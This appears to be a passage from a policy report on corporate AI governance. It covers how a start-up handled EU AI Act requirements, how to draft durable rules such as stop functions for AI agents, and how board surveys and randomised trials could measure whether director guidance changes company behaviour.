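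The team's responses fell into three patterns. Some requirements matched what the team wanted anyway. For example, the Act's rule on logging coincided with a plan to trace errors that customers reported, so one tool served both purposes. Other requirements described what the team already did. The rest struck the team as paperwork, including technical documentation and formal risk management, which ended up in a corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit". Developers said they already looked for risks while testing and debugging, and saw the formal process as something for auditors.

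Article 14 fell into the second pattern. The team judged that its product already allowed human oversight, because users reviewed the output, access was limited and the software took no action on its own. Its first task was to document this with screenshots and workflow diagrams, and it also planned warnings about automation bias. The judgement was reasonable for this product, since a user who ignores a suggestion has in effect stopped the system. But it would no longer hold if the company released an agent that could act by itself, and screenshots of the old design wouldn't show that.

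Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think the patterns depend on who seems to benefit. Developers engaged with requirements that helped users or themselves, and treated those that served outside checkers as a formality. Severe-risk assessment could also become a formality, because its benefits go mostly to people outside the company. But staff at a frontier developer may well care more about such assessments than this team cared about documentation, so the comparison is limited.

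The evidence comes from one small company, one workshop and a survey straight afterwards. An outside facilitator took separate notes and Papakyriakopoulos was independent of the company. This helps, but employees were answering questions from the colleague responsible for governance. One wrote of seeing governance "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight agreed that such requirements compete with product quality for time and money. The workshop changed how some people talked about the rules, but nobody yet knows how long that will last.

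### Wording that survives

Rule-makers can make the important parts of their text harder to lose, even though they can't control how an association edits it. The most useful step is to write one or two sentences that contain all five elements and invite associations to copy them without asking permission. An editor short of time will often paste a good sentence, but would have to summarise a principle spread over three pages.

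A requirement should name who must act and whom it protects. "Prevent the system from injuring patients" identifies the people to protect, whereas "manage the risks of AI" lets a company choose whose risks to count. Where a threshold has to vary, the rule-maker can require the company to set and record its own figure, as Britain's cyber code does with tolerances.

Each requirement should come with a reason, preferably one that matters to the staff who will carry it out. For a stop function, the reason could be that the engineer on call will need it at three in the morning. Templates should arrive at the same time as the rule. Eighteen months after the AI Act became law, the start-up was still waiting for the simplified documentation form that the Act promises to small companies, and didn't know whether to write the full version in the meantime.

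Rule-makers should also choose one distinctive term, such as "stop function", and use it every time, so that anyone can search for it in later guides. When an association asks for an endorsement or a foreword, the rule-maker can ask for a comparison table in return. CEN and CENELEC already include annexes in EN 18286 that match its clauses to the AI Act and to ISO/IEC 42001. The association's table would need an extra column for what it left out and why.

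The Australian wording on human control could be rewritten along these lines:

> For every AI system that can act without approval, the company names at least one person on each shift who may stop it at once, without asking anyone. The company sets a time limit for the stop, based on how quickly the system could harm someone. Staff test the stop before the system's first use and every six months afterward, check that it leaves no action half-finished, and keep the results.

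An association may still shorten this text, but anyone who compares the two versions will see within a few minutes if it has cut the time limit, the test or the person's right to act alone.

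## Measuring whether companies changed

The publisher of a guide can count downloads within a week, but finding out whether companies behave differently takes much longer and costs more. The evidence falls into six ordered stages, which the table applies to the expectation that staff can stop an AI agent.

| Rung | What it would look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Guide downloaded** | The company secretary has a copy | Count downloads |
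| **Topic discussed** | Directors ask who can stop each agent | Survey directors or read minutes |
| **Policy adopted** | A policy names the people who may stop an agent | Ask for the policy |
| **Control operating** | Staff test the stop on schedule, and it works in time | Have an auditor repeat a sample of tests |
| **Decision changed** | The company delays an agent that failed its test | Compare project files with what the company launched |
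| **Harm reduced** | Fewer customers suffer wrong payments than at similar companies | Compare incidents over several years |

Companies can go through the stages in a different order. For example, an engineer may build a stop function at a company whose directors have never discussed one. Some companies also stop at each stage, so a high rate of discussion is weak evidence that companies have controls.

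### Much discussion, few metrics

The most useful American figures come from NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, in which 146 respondents reported what their boards had done about AI. Of these, 62% said their full board had set aside time to discuss it, and 49% said their board had assessed its risks. Fewer boards had adopted a governance framework (36%), written AI into a committee's charter (27%) or audited where the company was using it (23%). Nine respondents, or 6%, said their board had set metrics for management's reports. NACD headed its analysis "Board Focus Improves While Governance Practices Lag".

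International figures on board discussion of AI are similar. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* surveyed 700 directors and executives across 56 countries and found that AI was still off the agenda for about a third of boards. Only 26% of directors discuss AI at every meeting, according to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*.

In March and April 2026, the Society for Corporate Governance and Deloitte surveyed the Society's members, who include company secretaries and in-house lawyers. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports that at public companies, 77% of respondents said management had briefed the board on AI in the past six months, but only 4% said AI competence had become a factor in evaluating the board or its directors. The survey dealt mostly with directors' own use of AI, for which 51% had no policy. Although many respondents help run board meetings,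 71% didn't know whether directors had used AI to prepare for them.

### Four answers on policies

Estimates of the share of American companies with an AI policy or framework range from 9% to 63%. The highest, cited in Morrison's *AI Governance* (2026), comes from *From Principles to Practice*, a survey of 130 executives by The Conference Board, a business research group. The lowest comes from *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), for which ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares, searched companies' public disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) cites a separate survey by Diligent, which sells software to boards.

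| Source | Whose answer | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | 130 executives, mostly at US public companies | An enterprise-wide framework or principles | 63% |
| NACD | 146 respondents from public company boards | A governance framework | 36% |
| Diligent, in Bloomberg Government | Public company directors | Formal board policies on AI governance or oversight | 22% |
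| ISS | Disclosures of 3,048 US companies | Disclosed AI policies | 9% |

All four figures could be accurate, because a set of principles is easier to adopt than a formal board policy and many companies don't publish their policies. The ISS count covers companies whether or not their directors belong to an institute or answer surveys, but it is best read as a minimum because it misses unpublished policies. The difference between any two of these figures doesn't measure progress, since they count different things.

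### Controls that companies say they have

The best figures on controls in use come from Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a regular survey now sponsored by the Australian government. In April and May 2025, the research firm asked 418 people who make decisions about AI strategy which of 45 practices their organisations had adopted. Each organisation had at least 20 employees and was using or introducing AI.

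Nearly half of the companies (49%) documented how they developed their AI systems. Fewer had a way for people to intervene in AI decisions (37%), tested their systems regularly and rigorously (34%), or had specific controls for autonomous systems (23%). Only 21% had assessed a vendor's performance claims when planning to use a model they could not examine. Although 46% said they had the government's AI Ethics Principles in place, which include accountability, only 25% had clearly assigned responsibility for using AI responsibly.

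These are still self-reports. In the 2024 edition, 78% of respondents said their use of AI was in line with responsible practice, but only 29% had implemented such practices, according to the Human Technology Institute's *Awareness to Action*.

The index's overall score is also flawed because it gives credit for plans. Fifth Quadrant gives two points for each practice an organisation has implemented and one point for each it plans to implement. An organisation that planned all 45 practices and had implemented none would score 50 out of 100, above the 2025 average of 43.

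None of these figures measures whether companies changed their decisions or reduced harm. An institute could start to measure changed decisions by asking directors to describe an AI project that their company delayed, altered or cancelled in the past year because of a risk. Reduced harm is more difficult to measure without a public record like the chemical plants' emissions reports. New incident-reporting laws may create one, but a good guide could increase reported incidents at first, because companies would notice more of them.

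### What annual reports add

Company filings don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the share that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). From 2021 to 2025, disclosed AI expertise among directors rose only from 1.5% to 2.7%, while expertise in technology generally rose from 20% to 51%.

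Other counts of risk disclosure use different methods but also show a steep rise. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites the Autonomy Institute's finding that 380 of 503 companies added or expanded passages on AI risk in their filings in 2025. It also cites a Maastricht University study in which 43% of filers mentioned AI risk in 2024, seven times the share in 2022.

Disclosure belongs near the "topic discussed" rung because a lawyer can add a paragraph on AI risk in an afternoon, and a company that omits a material risk may face a lawsuit. Recruiting a director who understands AI takes much more effort, so, unsurprisingly, the second figure has hardly moved.

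The 2.7% is also ambiguous, because The Conference Board describes these figures as shares of directors in one place and shares of companies in another. It could mean about 14 companies, or about 150 directors if boards average eleven members. The definition of expertise probably matters too, since ISS found at least one director with AI skills at 16% of the companies it covered. Directors can learn about AI without listing it in their biographies, so a low figure doesn't prove that boards are ignorant. But only 23% of the executives in The Conference Board's survey considered their boards highly fluent in AI.

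### How precise is 36%?

NACD reports that 36.30% of its 146 respondents had adopted a governance framework. That is 53 boards, assuming that no two respondents sit on the same one. If the 146 were a random sample, the uncertainty would be:

standard error = √(0.363 × 0.637 ÷ 146) ≈ 0.040

95% interval = 0.363 ± 1.96 × 0.040 ≈ 0.285 to 0.441

With a sample of 146 boards, the true share could plausibly be between about 28% and 44%, so the second decimal place in "36.30%" is not useful. If NACD asked another 146 boards the same question, the share would have to change by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

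The respondents were not a random sample, however. NACD had more than 24,000 members and received just over 200 responses to the whole survey, according to NACD's *Economic Uncertainty and Cyber Risks Top Board Priorities* (2025). Directors who are proud of their board's work on AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Suppose that boards with a framework were twice as likely to respond. A true share of 22% would then appear in the results as 36%:

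(2 × 22) ÷ (2 × 22 + 78) ≈ 0.36

That true share lies outside the 95% interval. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so a larger survey of equally keen volunteers would produce a narrower interval around the same wrong estimate.

### Why a rise proves little

In June 2026, 65% of public company respondents named AI among their boards' top issues for the next quarter, up from 27% in early 2025 (Sikora 2026, *NACD Quarterly Survey*). NACD issued a new edition of its cyber-risk handbook in 2026, but Sikora calls the April launch of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws, "clearly a driving factor" in the increase.

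Changes in survey wording can also look like changes in behaviour. In NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), 62% of respondents had set aside agenda time for AI, whereas in 2023, 23% said AI featured regularly in board conversations. A board that held one session on AI would count under the 2025 question but not the 2023 one. Among public companies, 53% of respondents in 2025 said their boards had asked management how AI could affect workforce needs. A year later, fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI, other emerging technologies and related workforce changes would affect talent strategy, according to NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026). The later question is more demanding, so despite the apparent fall, boards may not have done less.

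Companies may also pick up a guide because they already care about governance, so good practice among its users doesn't show that the guide caused it. Fifth Quadrant found that 95% of organisations with AI standards or guidelines had an AI strategy, compared with 83% of those without, and suggested that frameworks drive systematic planning. But careful organisations could be more likely to have both. The group without standards or guidelines also contained only 26 organisations, so chance alone could explain the gap.

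A comparison group that never saw the guide but was exposed to the same news removes much of this difficulty. Suppose the share of boards with an AI policy rises from 20% to 45% in a country with a guide, and from 18% to 38% in a similar country without one. The first country gained 25 points and the second gained 20, so the guide could account for at most about five points of the increase.

### Thousands of boardrooms

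Nicholas Davis, who co-wrote the Australian directors' guide, cites feedback in calling its first edition "instrumental" in getting thousands of boards, some of them outside Australia, to discuss AI in an organised way. The quote comes from UTS, the university that co-wrote the guide.

The evidence for the lowest rung is good. The AICD sent the first edition to its 52,000 members, people downloaded the resources more than 8,000 times in the first week, and over 400 members joined the launch webinar. Nobody has published a count of the discussions that followed. If each download came from a different director and one in four raised the subject at a meeting, the guide would have reached 2,000 boardrooms, but consultants, students and company staff also download guides, and some people download them twice.

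"Instrumental" is harder to support, because it means that the guide caused the discussions. Australian boards were also reading about ChatGPT, hearing from regulators and buying software that included AI. The Human Technology Institute's claim that its programme "catalysed action and investment" in AI governance has a similar weakness, because the examples it gives are engagement among leaders, an informal community of practice, and advice.

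Evidence from the higher rungs is mixed. According to AICD's *AI governance for directors*, Davis told directors when the first edition came out in June 2024 that about a third of organisations reported no AI governance and "very, very few" had a specific approach. After the Institute surveyed 419 leaders in late 2025, Davis put about 15% of organisations at the frontier of both adoption and good governance, Shaw reports. That suggests progress, but the two descriptions measure different things. The same survey found that 90% of organisations were using AI or planning to, up from 64% in 2022, so boards had more reason to discuss AI even without a guide.

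Only 20% had anything resembling an AI strategy, and Davis thought most of those were procurement plans. In Fifth Quadrant's survey, 90% of organisations using AI said they had a strategy tied to their wider business. The gap shows how much the results depend on the question asked.

Fifth Quadrant's index gives no sign of general improvement. Its average score fell by one point between the 2024 and 2025 editions, too small a change to distinguish from none, though the share of organisations in the top group rose from 8% to 12%. The firm had also added practices to the index to match the government's new voluntary standard, which may have lowered scores.

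The claim is therefore plausible for discussion but unproven for any change beyond that. The AICD had not yet published the full results of the 2025 survey when it released the second edition in June 2026. It could test its claim in the next survey by asking whether respondents' boards discussed the guide and what their companies did differently afterwards.

### Designs that could show an effect

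Four approaches would give better evidence. The first three create a comparison group. The fourth, an audit of decisions, improves what researchers measure and works best combined with one of the first three.

| Design | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Staggered release:** institutes in different countries publish the same guide at different times | The same survey everywhere before the first release, and institutes willing to wait | Directors can read a foreign guide online, and national laws change in the meantime |
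| **Matched non-members:** researchers compare members' companies with similar companies outside the institute | Membership lists, and outcome data for both groups | Directors who join may already care more about governance |
| **Random offer of training:** a lottery decides which companies get places first | More applicants than places, and a follow-up of everyone | Results apply only to companies that want the training |
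| **Audit of decisions:** assessors compare proposals with what companies launched | Access to project files, and a fixed definition of a change | Slow, expensive and dependent on companies' consent |

Director institutes could use the Global Network of Director Institutes (GNDI) to release guidance in different countries at different times. GNDI's *Governing in the age of disruption* reports low confidence among directors in their boards' ability to oversee AI. The network could repeat the same questions before and after each country's release. With ten countries, though, there would be only ten release dates to compare, however many directors answered.

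Matching members with similar non-members is cheaper, because researchers could use the disclosures that ISS collects on both. But it would measure only disclosed policies, which are weak evidence of change for the amount of work involved. Where a rule applies only above a certain size, researchers can compare companies just above and below the cutoff, as Iliev did to study audit fees. An institute could create a similar cutoff by offering a free course only to companies below a certain size.

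None of the comparisons suits frontier developers, because there are too few of them.

### A trial of one course

A lottery is the strongest of these designs because chance decides who goes first. If an institute wants to know whether its AI course leads companies to keep a list of the AI systems they use, a rough starting point is the 23% of NACD respondents whose boards had audited where the company uses AI.

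The institute invites applications and draws lots to decide which half of the companies get free places now and which half get them a year later. It should draw lots by company rather than by director, since a director who attends will talk to colleagues on the same board. It should also leave out companies that share a director. After a year, assessors who don't know which companies went first ask each company for its list and check it against software purchases.

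Suppose that attending raises the share of companies with a reliable list by 15 points, but only 60% of the companies that win a place use it. The average rise among all the winners is then 9 points, from 23% to 32%. Researchers must compare everyone who won a place with everyone who did not, because the companies that turn up are probably keener than the rest. The number of companies needed in each group is:

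n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.23 × 0.77 + 0.32 × 0.68) ÷ (0.32 − 0.23)² ≈ 382.03

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Rounding up gives 383 companies per group. If a fifth of the starting companies drop out before the assessors call, the institute has to start with 479 per group, or 958 in all. That is more than six times the number who answered NACD's question.

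The number of companies needed depends heavily on attendance. If every company that won a place used it, 144 per group would be enough before allowing for dropouts. An institute could therefore save money by asking applicants to commit to a date before it draws lots.

The assessors could also study decisions in more depth at 50 companies from each group. Reading the files on ten recent AI projects at each company, 1,000 in all, would take one person about a year at two hours per file. The sample would be too small to detect a modest difference between the groups, but it would give a first estimate of how often a risk review changes an AI project.

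The institute could instead email a guide to a random half of its members before the rest. This would cost almost nothing, but the effect would be much harder to detect. The first Australian guide had 8,000 downloads in its first week, equal to about 15% of the AICD's membership. If 15% of recipients downloaded a guide, and downloading had the same 15-point effect as the course, the average rise across the mailing list would be only 2.3 points, and the institute would need about 5,400 companies in each group to detect it.
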